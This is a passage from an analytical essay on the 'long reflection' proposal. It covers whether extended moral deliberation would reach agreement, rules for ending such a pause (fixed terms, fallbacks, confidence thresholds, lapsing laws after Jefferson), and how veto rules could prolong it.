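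Defenders of the long reflection can reply that it needs to hold back only a few very large choices. Ord asks for confidence before actions that could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of humanity's future, and the layout of suburbs doesn't do that. Preserving option value doesn't require freezing society either. The government in the forest example has to leave the forest standing, but it can change anything else. Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, to give people longer to consider especially important actions. He and Ord may therefore disagree less than the tone of his post suggests, although "limited times" implies far less than many centuries.

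The reply works best for interstellar probes, where the irreversible step is a single launch and it is fairly clear what the ban forbids. It is much less convincing for some of the other choices on Ord's and MacAskill's lists. Genetic improvement would probably spread as suburbs did, one family at a time, as parents tried not to leave their own children behind. People might also hand moral questions over to AI gradually, by taking its advice a little more often each year, without telling it to find out what is right and then do it. A ban on single, large decisions would miss both changes. To cover them, it would have to control many small choices, and much of Hanson's objection would then apply again.

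A narrow ban would also let values drift. Some of that drift would be the moral learning that the pause is meant to allow, but some would be fashion or a growing attachment to the pause itself. After 2,000 years, humanity could still be able to launch its probes but have nobody who wants to.

If the ban can be confined to a few large choices, it becomes much easier to live under, but there is also less reason to end it soon. In the worked example, each halving of the losses from delay adds about a century to the best waiting time. A society that had given up only interstellar travel would feel far less pressure to finish its reflection than one that had also stopped developing its medicine and its cities.

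## Whether long reflection would reach an answer

The case for waiting assumes that people who reflect for long enough will get closer to an answer. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker quotes MacAskill as saying that, if there is a correct moral view, he would hope that "incredibly well informed people" with a vast amount of time, perhaps with augmented intellects, "would converge on that answer". Convergence means that people who start from different values reach the same view through reflection, not because somebody makes them agree.

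A long reflection could find the correct moral view only if one exists and people have far more knowledge and time than they have now. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that people should avoid committing to one method of moral inquiry during the reflection. He said they should rely on improvements that look good on almost any view, such as higher intelligence, a better understanding of the world, more empathy and more cooperation. For fundamental questions that people still could not resolve, he suggested a compromise in which part of civilization might pursue art and flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss.

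By 2025 MacAskill had become doubtful. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse conclude that most people with power are unlikely both to reach the right view of what makes a future good and to want to act on it, even if no catastrophe or early lock-in gets in the way. They have in mind a world where AI systems far more capable than people help with the thinking, but most of their argument applies equally to 10 billion people debating without that help.

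### The argument against convergence

They first consider how much agreement humanity would need to reach a "mostly great" future, meaning one with at least half the value of the best future it could feasibly achieve. They argue in a companion essay that very few likely futures qualify. If so, people who agreed on most things could still fail to reach one. Two groups might both want to cure disease and then end poverty, but eventually face a choice where the best future for one group rules out the best future for the other.

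Today's agreement is weak evidence that people would agree in the end. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone had plenty of both, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would start to want different things. For example, a life designed for the most intense pleasure might contain hardly any desires to satisfy.

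People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president received a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Someone who saw only the result might take this change for moral convergence.

Past moral progress is not much better evidence, according to Forethought. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have improved by present standards, but those standards came out of the same history. Much of the progress also depended on people who could protest against their own treatment. Chickens can't protest, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. People who will exist only if somebody decides to create them can't protest either, and neither can digital minds designed to enjoy servitude.

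Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if there are moral facts than if there are not, but that the truth would probably strike most people as strange, even alien. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must feel some reluctance to do it. If so, people might avoid learning moral truths that would mean giving up a great deal. Other philosophers think someone can believe an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it, so a whole society might learn the truth and carry on as before.

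If there are no moral facts, a view can be right only for a particular person, perhaps because that person would hold it after ideal reflection. People might then correct all their factual and logical errors and still disagree, because they began with different values. Even two utilitarians would need to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has had yet. Without moral facts, nothing would lead them both to the same answers.

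Some readers of the essay replied that after reflection they would probably want other people to get what they want too. MacAskill (2025), in the collected *Better Futures* series, compares this prediction to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be a best friend for life. The two children will change too much for anyone to be confident of that.

The part of the argument that assumes moral facts exist is less convincing when applied to a long reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a strange moral truth could move people in a short time, and compare the task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. But a long reflection would allow thousands of years to bring up people who found the idea less strange than the priest would.

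The argument also depends on the claim that good futures are a narrow target. If many different futures would be nearly as good as the best, approximate agreement would be enough, and people could reach it without settling which experiences are best. Ord asks only for confidence in the broad shape of what humanity is aiming at, so MacAskill seems to need considerably more agreement from the long reflection than Ord does.

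### Drift and the pull of good arguments

MacAskill gives a simple mathematical model of how views might diverge, in which everyone starts at the same point and wanders at random. The expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so it is ten times as large after 10,000 years as after 100.

In this model, good arguments have no effect. In the interview *Will MacAskill*, Dwarkesh Patel raised a related worry that if moral progress is a random walk and humanity has been lucky so far, another thousand years might undo the gains. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't a random walk in general, because good arguments exert a weak force on it.

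Adding a weak pull to the model shows what difference good arguments could make. Suppose views lie along a single scale. Each century, good arguments move each person's view a fixed fraction of the way toward the right answer, while chance moves it one step in either direction. The table shows the typical distance, in steps, between two people who began with the same view.

| Length of reflection | No pull | Arguments close 1 percent a century | Arguments close 10 percent a century |
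|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 years | 14 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 million years | 141 | 10 | 3.2 |

A weak pull limits how far people drift apart, so their disagreement grows to a certain size and stays there. For them to converge fully, the random steps would also have to shrink, as they might if people gradually ran out of new considerations.

The average view could still move towards the right answer while individuals remained scattered around it. With a 1 percent pull, a population that started 20 steps away would on average be about 7 steps away after 10,000 years. But this assumes that people's random steps are independent and so cancel out. Fashion moves many people the same way at once, which moves the average too.

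### The record so far

Moral philosophers don't seem to have converged much in recent history. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that utilitarianism was basically the dominant view among moral philosophers in the early twentieth century. Then many philosophers came to think that moral statements only express attitudes, which left them little to investigate. John Rawls revived the subject in the early 1970s with *A Theory of Justice*, and his arguments helped turn the profession against utilitarianism.

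In 2018, MacAskill guessed from memory, without citing a survey, that about two thirds of philosophers rejected consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on its outcomes, and about one third accepted it. He found the arguments for consequentialism more compelling, but put its chance of being right at about 50 percent because so many of his peers disagreed. His uncertainty suggests that philosophers were not close to agreement.

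Evidence is mixed on whether the wider public's values are converging. According to Forethought, the World Values Survey finds that as societies industrialize, they tend to move from traditional values towards secular ones, and then towards self-expression. Most countries that are not democracies now pretend to be, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago. But MacAskill also cites a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which found that values in Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over 40 years. The gap was widest on issues such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia, where acceptance rose in Europe and the Americas but stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia. MacAskill had not vetted the study, and he warns that the result depends on which values researchers measure.

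We can infer little from any of this about the next 10,000 years. A survey of philosophers repeated after a decade would cover a thousandth of that time, and a swing between theories could be due to progress, fashion or a change in who gets hired. In the table, people under a 1 percent pull are still almost as far apart after 1,000 years as people under no pull. People in a long reflection might go many centuries without knowing whether they were converging.

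### Goods that conflict

Stocker has a different reason for doubting that reflection would end in agreement. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that genuine goods can conflict. People might agree about what is valuable and still find that no single society could contain all of it.

Stocker's main example is the conflict between the classical and Christian ideals. Both recommend things that are plainly good, and both have shaped Western thought for two thousand years. Yet he argues that nobody has built a state on the classical model without systematically breaking Christian rules. The classical tradition is also divided. Athens offered broad citizenship and political participation, while Sparta had kings, few citizens and compulsory military service. Stocker concedes that most value systems may share something like the Golden Rule, but it is far too general to show how a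 whole civilization should live.

The two ideals have gone unreconciled for two thousand years, a fifth of MacAskill's 10,000, which is some evidence that a long reflection would not reach an answer. However, few people in that time were trying to reconcile them, and many were trying to make one of them win.

If Berlin is right, reflection could still reach the answer that several incompatible ways of life are worth having. People could act on that answer by dividing up resources. In Forethought's example, a majority with ordinary values turns the Milky Way into its idea of utopia, and a minority of total utilitarians takes all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets nearly everything it wants. Other groups could share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society that is both blissful and wise.

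Division works badly when people care about what happens everywhere. Sparta lived off the labour of the helots, a population it held in bondage, and an opponent of slavery would still object if a society did the same in another galaxy. Division also fails when two groups each want as much as they can get and have no use for a shared project. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

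Bargaining is also dangerous because a group might threaten to create something terrible unless others meet its demands. MacAskill calculates that if 1 percent of all resources went into carrying out such threats, and bad outcomes counted 100 times as much as good ones, the future would be worse than nothing.

### How the set-up shapes the result

The outcome of a reflection may also depend on who designs it and how. Moorhouse and MacAskill credit the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with developing this argument at length. When people try to work out what they would believe under ideal conditions, they first have to choose the conditions. They must decide how to weigh their first intuitions against a simple theory, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their starting views. If there are no moral facts, nothing outside their own preferences can determine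 which choices are correct.

People who disagree about an answer can move their disagreement into the design of the procedure for reaching it, where a small change can alter the result. The economist John Harsanyi asked what principle people would choose for their society if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. He proved that, given standard assumptions about rational choice, they would maximize total welfare. Rawls adopted the thought experiment but removed the information about probabilities, and concluded that people would protect whoever was worst off. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that Rawls made this change because he already thought utilitarianism was false. Rawls's defenders would say that he had good reasons for the change.

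A long reflection would face many choices of this kind. Someone who hears the case for treating strangers and family alike before the case for special duties to one's children may weigh the two differently from someone who hears them in the opposite order. If one group has more children than another, counting heads will favour it in the long run. Enhancement raises the same problem, because greater empathy might make people more receptive to moral views that focus on suffering. Stocker objects that whether people should enhance themselves is one of the main questions a long reflection is supposed to answer, so requiring enhancement before it starts would settle that question in advance.

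Lukas Gloor, who has written about reflecting on one's values, adds that the pause itself would change the people in it. Many dedicated altruists formed their values out of something like desperation about the state of the world. In a long reflection, other people would already have dealt with the worst problems or put them on hold. A generation without urgent causes might grow up with different values from one that had fought slavery or famine. Gloor doesn't claim that those values would be worse. But someone would have to judge whether the change was a benefit of the reflection or a distortion, and the reflection would already have changed the people best placed to judge.

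Despite these difficulties, some designs would be bad on almost any view, such as one that excluded half of humanity or punished dissent. MacAskill's list of broadly acceptable improvements is a sensible response, but it leaves many designs open, and these might lead to different answers.

### Whether a sheltered society would reason worse

If the pause halted growth and competition, good arguments might persuade fewer people. Larks argues that practical problems reward accurate thinking. A tribe with false beliefs about its prey goes hungry, and a firm that misunderstands its customers loses money. People who have to follow an argument carefully in engineering or trade learn habits they can also use in moral philosophy.

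Without those pressures, Larks expects ideas to spread for worse reasons. An idea might spread because it is fun to believe, because it makes the believer look good, or because its supporters shame anyone who doubts it. In an economy without growth, people can get richer only at one another's expense, so they have a motive to invent moral reasons why they deserve more.

One reply is that competition doesn't settle moral questions. Factory farming is a competitive industry whose managers know a great deal about their animals and customers, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. MacAskill told Patel that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He also thinks a strong force drives economic growth but not moral progress. If only one society among thousands were growing, it would eventually make up almost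 the whole world economy, whatever its morals.

Larks can accept all of this, because the claim is that people learn to think by competing, not that the winners are right. Some moral questions also depend on facts about the world. People can't easily judge how valuable autonomy is without knowing what happens when they have it. Similarly, people came to care about internet privacy by using the internet, not by thinking about privacy for 4,500 years.

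The evidence for the effect is thin, consisting of a single historical case and a personal judgement. Larks mentions Japan's long period of isolation, which as far as Larks knows produced no great advance in the search for truth, and argues that universities have been more vulnerable than businesses to ideas that have little to do with truth.

Some of MacAskill's examples suggest that what a society rewards matters more than how much pressure it is under. He told Patel that, on one account, Baghdad's scientific golden age ended when political changes made theology more rewarding than science. He also thinks Athens rewarded intellectual inquiry more than Sparta did, and Sparta faced plenty of military competition. If that is right, a peaceful society could reason well as long as it rewarded people for finding errors.

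Such rewards would be hard to design when nobody can check the answers. MacAskill would discourage lying and brainwashing, but Larks points out that bad ideas can spread without either. Researchers may avoid a question because they expect its answer to make them unpopular, or rerun an analysis until it supports what they already believe.

The strength of the objection depends on what the pause forbids. If progress continued in most areas, as Ord expects, engineers and traders would still have plenty of experience of being wrong. The objection applies mainly to a harsher pause that restricts economic growth.

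### Migration as a test

MacAskill would get practical feedback from cultural diversity combined with fairly free migration. People's choice of where to live is harder to fake than an argument, because moving takes money and effort.

Larks has two doubts about it. One is that a society can be pleasant to live in because it relies on other societies. Suppose one country raises many children, and a slightly happier neighbour raises almost none but takes in the first country's young adults. The neighbour would rank higher on migration figures, even though it could not survive without the first country. Investigators could partly correct for this by asking whether a society could support itself if everyone lived as its members do.

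The other doubt is about MacAskill's suggested limit on any one country's population. A country that attracted enough people would reach the limit and have to turn newcomers away, so migration would stop providing evidence about the most popular places. Larks adds that people might rush to get in before the limit took effect. Governments could count applications instead of arrivals, but applying is much easier than moving, so applications are weaker evidence.

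Even without a population limit, migration would test only part of what the reflection is about. It would show where migrants prefer to live, but a country could attract millions of them and still be badly wrong about how to treat those who can't leave, such as farm animals, and about whether it is right to create vast numbers of new people.

### What follows for the pause

If views converge, people have a reason to end the pause, though they might have converged on a mistake. Pressure to conform can also produce agreement, as it did among the Mormons. Agreement would be more convincing if several societies had reached it separately, by different methods, and if dissenters had been safe throughout. The value of separate agreement is a better argument for cultural diversity than the evidence from migration.

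If views settle into stable disagreement, more reflection will not remove it, and people would have to choose between a compromise and an indefinite pause. Forethought notes that the result of any bargain depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. If the pause continues by default, those who are content with it can hold out until those who want it to end make concessions.

If views keep changing, the reflection has no natural end, and humanity's future will depend on when it happens to decide. Waiting for views to settle could take forever and might not help, because if nothing moves views towards the truth, a society that began with better values than most would tend to lose them.

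The value of a long reflection therefore depends heavily on what happens if people fail to agree. Take the earlier case in which humanity gets a tenth of the possible value without reflection and all of it if reflection succeeds, and suppose the chance of convergence is only 5 percent. If going ahead now is worth 1, convergence is worth 10. If the pause ends whether or not people agree, and failing to agree leaves them no better or worse off than going ahead now, reflection is worth 1.45 on average. If the pause ends only when people agree, and a pause that never ends is worth nothing, reflection is worth 0.5 on average.

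## Rules for ending the reflection

A reflection that ends only when people agree may never end, so its supporters need to say what else would end it. Ord would require sufficient confidence before each potentially irreversible step, but this condition leaves open who would judge the confidence and how long people should wait if it never comes. MacAskill deliberately left the length open in 2018, saying that humanity should put itself in a position to take as long as it needs.

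In *Investigating the Long Reflection* (EA Forum, July 2023), Yannick Muehlhaeuser says he thinks the clearest endpoint is a high level of confidence in one moral view or a set of compatible ones. People whose views differ but can coexist could negotiate a framework in which everyone pursues their own idea of the good. But he suspects that neither may happen, and says people should prepare for that outcome most of all. He would therefore make sure in advance that the reflection is temporary. Since nobody can foresee the right length, he would supplement a time limit with a measure of how much people still change their minds in response to new information and one another's arguments. He would also have people agree beforehand on a compromise, such as dividing resources or giving control to whichever coalition wins a vote under rules already set.

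The criticism that the long reflection has no stopping rule applies to MacAskill's account and mostly to Ord's, which includes a condition for stopping but no way to tell whether people have met it. It applies less to Muehlhaeuser's, although he gives no numbers and doesn't say who would do the measuring. Few others have addressed the question. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, looked for discussion of how people should divide or combine their claims on the future after reflecting, found nothing substantial, and listed Muehlhaeuser's section on stopping as one of the two most relevant pieces.

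### Six rules and three cases

Ord and Muehlhaeuser between them suggest six rules. The reflection could run for a fixed term. It could end when nearly everyone holds the same view, or when disagreement has stopped changing and the opposing groups strike a bargain. It could end when people have largely stopped changing their minds, or when their confidence passes a threshold. Or people could agree at the outset on a fallback, such as a division of resources or a set vote, that takes effect on a certain date.

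A rule for ending the reflection should work whether or not the reflection goes well. Views might converge on the right answer in 300 years. People might instead settle into two camps, with 60 and 40 percent of the population, and never agree. Or important new arguments might keep appearing and change many people's minds every century.

The online note *thinking (ever better) will continue* argues that thinking has no natural end, because people can always learn to think better and mathematics doesn't seem to be running out of interesting problems. Its author thinks history is very unlikely to consist of an era of working things out followed by an era of acting on the answers. If that is right, people will have to act before they have finished thinking, so a stopping rule has to specify when they have thought enough to take a particular step.

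The table assumes that the fixed term and the fallback both fall due after 1,000 years.

| Rule | Views converge in 300 years | Views never converge | New considerations keep appearing | Who could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Ends 700 years late | Ends without an answer | Ends, perhaps too early | Whoever sets the term, and groups that prepare for its last day |
| Convergence on one view | Ends on time | Never ends | Never ends, or ends too early in a lull | Dissenters who like the pause, and anyone able to silence dissent |
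| Stable disagreement, then a bargain | Ends on time, with nothing to bargain over | Ends if the camps strike a deal | Never ends, or ends too early in a lull | Any camp that gains by holding out |
| How much people change their minds | Ends soon after 300 years | Ends without an answer | Never ends | Whoever controls schools, the media or the survey |
| Threshold of confidence | Ends, perhaps thousands of years late | Ends too early or never, depending on whose confidence counts | Probably never ends | Whoever judges the confidence |
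| Fallback agreed in advance | Ends 700 years late | Ends with a settlement | Ends, perhaps too early | Whoever drafts it, and groups that can add to their numbers |

### Rules with a date

A fixed term and a fallback with a set date are the only two of the six rules that need no judgement about the state of the debate. If views converge early, waiting out the extra 700 years would put about 0.000014 percent of the reachable universe out of reach, on Ord's figures, though the loss to the people who live through those years may be much greater.

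The loss from stopping too early could be much greater. In the earlier example, a choice is worth 100 if right and −100 if wrong. If the chance of error halves every century, acting after 1,000 years is worth 99.9 on average. If it falls to a half of its starting value after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on, acting then is worth 93. If it falls by only 1% of its current value each century, acting then is worth 28, although a long enough wait would bring the value close to 100. Those setting the term would not know which of these rates applied.

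A known end date also encourages groups to race. Every group would know centuries in advance when the ban would lapse, and the best equipped could have probes ready to launch that day. A group that expected to win would have little reason to compromise beforehand.

A fallback removes this problem if it settles who gets what. In 2018 MacAskill floated giving 10 billion people equal shares of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. (On Ord's estimate of how many galaxies are within reach, each person would get two.) MacAskill thought the outcome would be pretty good. His main doubt was that there might be a correct answer about what is valuable, and many of the owners would miss it.

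If the camps are split 60–40, an equal division per head gives the smaller camp 40 percent of the resources, while a winner-takes-all vote gives it nothing. The larger camp will prefer the vote. People are more likely to agree on a fallback at the start, when they don't yet know which side they or their descendants will be on, than after a thousand years of argument. That is a good reason to settle the fallback in advance, although even then people will have some idea of which side is likely to win.

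They would also need to settle who gets a share. Aldred asks whether shares should go to each person or to each being with moral standing, perhaps weighted by how much it matters morally. This is one of the questions the reflection is meant to answer, so a fallback that took effect would partly prejudge it. Equal shares per head would also reward groups for having more children, or for creating many digital minds if those count. Counting only people alive at the start would prevent this, but unless lifespans had grown enormously, none of them would live to use their shares.

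The terms of the fallback deserve debate because they may largely determine the reflection's value. In the previous section's example, going ahead now is worth 1, convergence is worth 10, and the chance of convergence is 5 percent. If the fallback takes effect whenever people fail to converge, improving it by a tenth adds about as much value as raising the chance of convergence by one percentage point.

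### Rules that depend on agreement

A convergence rule works only if views converge. It also gives small groups a lot of power. If 95 percent of people have to agree, a group of 6 percent that enjoys the pause can prolong it by declining to be persuaded. People who want the pause to end can manufacture agreement by making dissent dangerous or by wording the question so vaguely that nearly everyone says yes.

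Broad agreement can be mistaken, as it was about slavery. Many ancient societies accepted slavery for centuries, and a survey of free citizens in Aristotle's time would probably have found broad support for it and little sign of change. If a long reflection had been under way then, a rule that ended it once views converged or stopped changing could have left slavery intact. Surveying the slaves too would have helped, but someone would first have had to recognize that their views should count.

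A rule based on stable disagreement has an advantage over a convergence rule because it can end the reflection even if people never agree. Once a 60–40 split had held steady for, say, two centuries, the camps would have to negotiate. But a camp that likes the pause is not obliged to finish reflecting, and a camp that sees a settlement coming can delay it by announcing that its members are reconsidering.

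A fallback that took effect on a set date would limit how much either camp could gain by waiting. If the fallback were an equal division per person, each camp would know its share and would accept only a deal that improved on it. They might still find one, for example by trading nearby galaxies for a larger number of distant ones. If the fallback were a winner-takes-all vote, the larger camp would have no reason to offer anything.

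### Measuring minds

Muehlhaeuser's measure of how much people still change their minds is the most original of the six. It makes sense to continue the reflection while people are learning from one another, but more time will probably add little once they stop.

People can change their minds without making progress. Suppose two camps are equal in size, and every decade 2 percent of each crosses over to the other. If the reflection could end only when surveys found that individuals had stopped changing their minds, it would go on forever, although the balance of opinion never moved. If surveys tracked only the balance, the reflection would end almost at once, even if people on both sides were finding much better reasons for their views.

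The more serious weakness is that a society that has stopped thinking gets the same score as one that has finished reflecting. Whoever controls the schools could end the pause by teaching children not to reconsider. Those who wanted it to continue could pay for a steady supply of new arguments, or say in the survey that they were still undecided. Investigators could guard against some of this by giving a random sample of people the strongest opposing arguments and several months to think about them. But whoever chose the arguments would have considerable influence over the result.

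Ord's standard of confidence is attractive because it depends on the chance of making a terrible mistake, which is what matters. But it doesn't translate into a single number, because the right threshold depends on how much is lost by waiting. In the example where the chance of error halves each century, people should act once it falls below 4 percent if each century of delay loses 4 percent. If delay loses only the galaxies that move out of reach, they should wait until the chance of error falls below one in 50 million.

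It also matters whose confidence counts. If each of the two camps is 99 percent sure of its own view, either could claim to have met the standard in the first year. If people instead lower their confidence because others disagree, as MacAskill does when he puts the chance that consequentialism is right at about 50 percent, neither camp will be very confident while the other remains.

Even people who have converged on a view could face a long wait before ending the reflection. Suppose they want to be 99 percent sure that no new argument will overturn their view in the next century, and their only evidence is how long the view has lasted. Laplace's rule of succession would then require 98 centuries without such an argument, so a reflection that reached its answer in 300 years would last about 10,100 years. A good explanation of why everyone came to agree might shorten this considerably. If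 every century has instead overturned the prevailing view, people would probably never reach the 99 percent threshold. After ten such centuries, the rule gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will overturn it again.

No single rule does well in all three cases, but people could combine several. They could end the pause once nearly everyone had agreed for a century, and negotiate if disagreement held steady for two centuries. If neither rule had ended the pause after 1,000 years, they could divide resources as agreed at the start. The pause would then last about 400 years if views converged in 300, and at most 1,000 if they never did. If new considerations kept appearing, it would end after 1,000 years whether or not people were ready, and they would be most tempted to move the date in this case.

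### Laws that lapse

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes a different kind of time limit, under which major new laws and institutions would lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorize them. His reason is that AI of human ability or better could make it possible to uphold commitments indefinitely. He thinks temporary commitments are especially suitable for decisions that nobody yet has the wisdom to make well, such as how to use resources in space. He warns that he has not vetted the essay's proposals deeply and expects many to prove misguided.

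Jefferson's letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, is a historical precedent. It argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it and enjoy what it produces but may not burden those who come after. Jefferson concluded that a generation can't bind its successors to pay its debts or to obey its constitution or laws.

Jefferson calculated how long a law should last from a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a society in which 23,994 people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. Half of its 348,417 people over 21 would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, he argued, most of the adults alive when the law passed would be dead, and anyone who still enforced it would be using force without right.

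Jefferson's number depends on mortality, so it would grow if people lived longer. If everyone lived for 10,000 years, as one of Hanson's commenters imagined, half of the adults alive at any moment would die within about 5,000 years, and Jefferson's method would let a law stand that long. A fixed period, such as MacAskill's 20 years, would not grow with lifespans.

Jefferson argued that a generation's power to repeal a law would be equivalent to an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, people cannot all assemble, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts representatives, so a law that lapses is easier to manage than one that people have to repeal. This is a strong argument for putting an expiry date on the pause, because its supporters might well include the people best placed to obstruct a repeal.

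According to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025), Madison summarized Jefferson's argument that laws should expire and then rebutted it. He feared that property would lose value as each expiry approached, and he thought that people tacitly consent to a law if they don't openly object to it. If nobody spoke up, the pause would continue on Madison's view and end on Jefferson's.

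Requiring renewal every 20 years is riskier for the reflection than for Jefferson's ordinary laws. A parliament that carelessly lets a tax law lapse can pass it again the next month, but nobody can call back a probe launched while the pause has lapsed. A reflection of 10,000 years would need about 500 renewals. If each had a 1 percent chance of failing, the pause would last about 2,000 years on average, and its chance of reaching 10,000 would be less than 1 percent. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a failure risk of about one in 720 at each renewal. A waiting period of several years between a lapse and the first legal launch would give people time to reinstate the pause if it had lapsed by accident.

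Regular renewal requires each generation to decide whether to continue the reflection, but it also leaves open the hardest question, which is how to decide. As with the EverBetter Wine, the reasons for waiting another 20 years may look as good at the hundredth renewal as at the first, so voters would still need something like the rules above. Review dates have also passed without effect, though MacAskill can cite the satellite organization Intelsat, where permanent agreements did replace interim ones.

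MacAskill's variant measures time by computation, so a law would end after computers had done a certain amount of work. If AI systems do most of the thinking, they might do more reflection in 20 years than people could in thousands of years. Suppose a law allows as much computation as the world would do in 20 years at the present rate. If that rate doubled every year, the law would lapse in just under four years.

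A clock of this kind is easy to tamper with. People could end the pause early by running pointless calculations, or prolong it by restricting the supply of chips. Most computing also has nothing to do with moral philosophy, so counting only the computing that people devote to the reflection would track its progress better. But an official would then have to decide which calculations qualified.

### Deciding how long to decide

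All of these proposals require people to choose a rule, and choosing well takes thought. They must decide how long to spend choosing, which seems to require first deciding how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists have studied this regress for individual decisions, and Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether there really is a problem.

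Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of someone whose basic problem is how much to save for retirement. The saver can also choose among ways of deciding, some slower and more careful than others, and among ways of picking one of those. For the long reflection, the basic problem is whether to settle the stars. The higher-level problems are how long to reflect on that and how to choose the length.

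One reply is that the regress ends if a theorist follows it far enough. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, keeps adding options for thinking further about the options already on the list. He proves that eventually another round adds nothing new, though this may take more than an ordinary infinite sequence of rounds. A theorist can then consistently assume that a person with limited powers of reasoning picks what looks best from the full list, including every way of thinking more.

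This result helps defend a kind of economic model, but it is much less useful to people who have to choose a date for ending the reflection. Lipman states that the person in the model doesn't work through the sequence, which is the theorist's way of describing the choice. The person's view of the options may also be badly wrong.

One could also reply that higher levels of thought all lead to the same action. Thorstad notes that one such result, by Philippe Mongin, holds only for a procedure that gives the same action whatever the world is like, which is usually irrational because it ignores evidence. A fixed term has a similar fault, because it avoids further argument about timing by ignoring whatever people learn along the way. Reasonable methods of choosing a length also do not all agree. In the earlier examples, small changes in the assumptions moved the best wait from a few centuries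 to more than 600,000 years.

Jon Elster's answer is to stop deliberating at some level and settle for something good enough. Thorstad objects that a person still has to decide what counts as good enough, and can deliberate about that too. But Elster's advice suits the long reflection fairly well if people learn quickly. In the example where the chance of error halves every century and only galaxies are lost, stopping after 24 centuries when 25 would be best loses less than a millionth of a point out of 100, so people only need to avoid stopping far too early or never stopping. If they learn slowly, a rough guess could be off by hundreds of thousands of years, and Elster's advice is much less reassuring.

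Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. On many views, he says, people face only the first few levels, because they can't act on considerations any higher up. If they do face more, it may be rational to do nothing at a very high level, since deliberating there would be too demanding and unreliable. People can also choose a sensible procedure that leads them to the wrong action, and the procedure doesn't make that action right. This seems the best of the replies. It means that the founders of a long reflection could reasonably pick a rule after a limited debate, but also that the rule could give the wrong result when it is applied, and the people alive then might see that it had.

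### What could bind the successors

A reflection of 10,000 years would span about 500 generations, and any of them could rewrite the founders' rule for ending it. They might have a good reason, such as learning something the founders didn't know, or they might simply have come to like the pause.

The founders could try to make the end date impossible to change. This would be a narrow form of lock-in, because it would fix a date but not people's values. It could still do great harm. If a new argument in year 990 of the reflection showed that settling the galaxy would be a disaster, the ban would still lapse ten years later, and a single group that disagreed could then start settling it.

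A softer commitment would be a supermajority requirement of the kind Ord favours. It helps only if it applies to extending the pause, so that a determined minority can end it. A supermajority requirement for ending the pause would let a minority keep it going.

Jefferson's principle that no generation may bind the next counts against both a permanent ban on settling the stars and the launch of self-replicating probes. The launch would bind later generations far more tightly, because they could repeal a ban but not undo a launch. Someone who took the principle seriously would probably forbid the launch and set an expiry date for the ban, but would still have to worry about what would happen when it expired.

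The founders could also let later generations extend the pause any number of times, with each extension at most half as long as the term before it. After a first term of 1,000 years, the extensions could last 500 years, then 250, then 125, and the total would stay below 2,000 years however many there were. Each generation would keep some freedom to respond to what it had learned, and everyone would see the end coming as the extensions got shorter.

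A later generation could repeal the halving rule too. To prevent that, the founders would need something outside the law, such as an enforcer that the later generation couldn't overrule, but this would bring back the lock-in they wanted to avoid. Otherwise the limit would last only as long as people respected it. They might respect it if many of them had made plans for the end, for instance because the agreed division had promised them a share of the galaxies. But someone in year 1,990 of the reflection with a good argument for another century of thought could still try to persuade them to extend it.

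## Why those who could end the pause might not

Later generations could repeal a rule for ending the pause, or keep it and never use it. Robin Hanson warns that the reflection could last forever. He argues that centuries without practically irreversible change would make many people fond of a static world, and that a requirement of strong consensus would then let a small group of them veto every proposal to end it.

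The argument is strongest if people grow fond of the pause and a small group can block its end. If a bare majority could end the pause, it would last only as long as most people wanted it. A small group with the power to block the end would need some other reason to object if nobody had grown fond of the pause.

### Whether anyone asked for a consensus

Hanson reads the proposal as requiring a strong consensus. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early remarks, in which he hopes for "a convergent goal" that people with different values could all support. He presents this as the ideal because it would let people coordinate, but he also allows for compromise and proposes no vote, threshold or veto.

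Ord's phrase "sufficiently confident" describes a state of mind, not a share of the vote, and his proposal doesn't include the veto that Hanson describes. But Ord favours a large supermajority for choices that close off many others, and this would presumably apply to launching interstellar probes. If the threshold were three quarters, any group with more than a quarter of the votes could prolong the ban. Hanson has a much smaller group in mind, but a threshold of 95 percent would come close to his description.

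### What the voting rule does

If twenty governments can each veto ending the pause, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of agreeing to end it, the chance that all twenty agree is only about 36 percent (0.95 to the twentieth power). With 100 such governments, it is about 0.6 percent.

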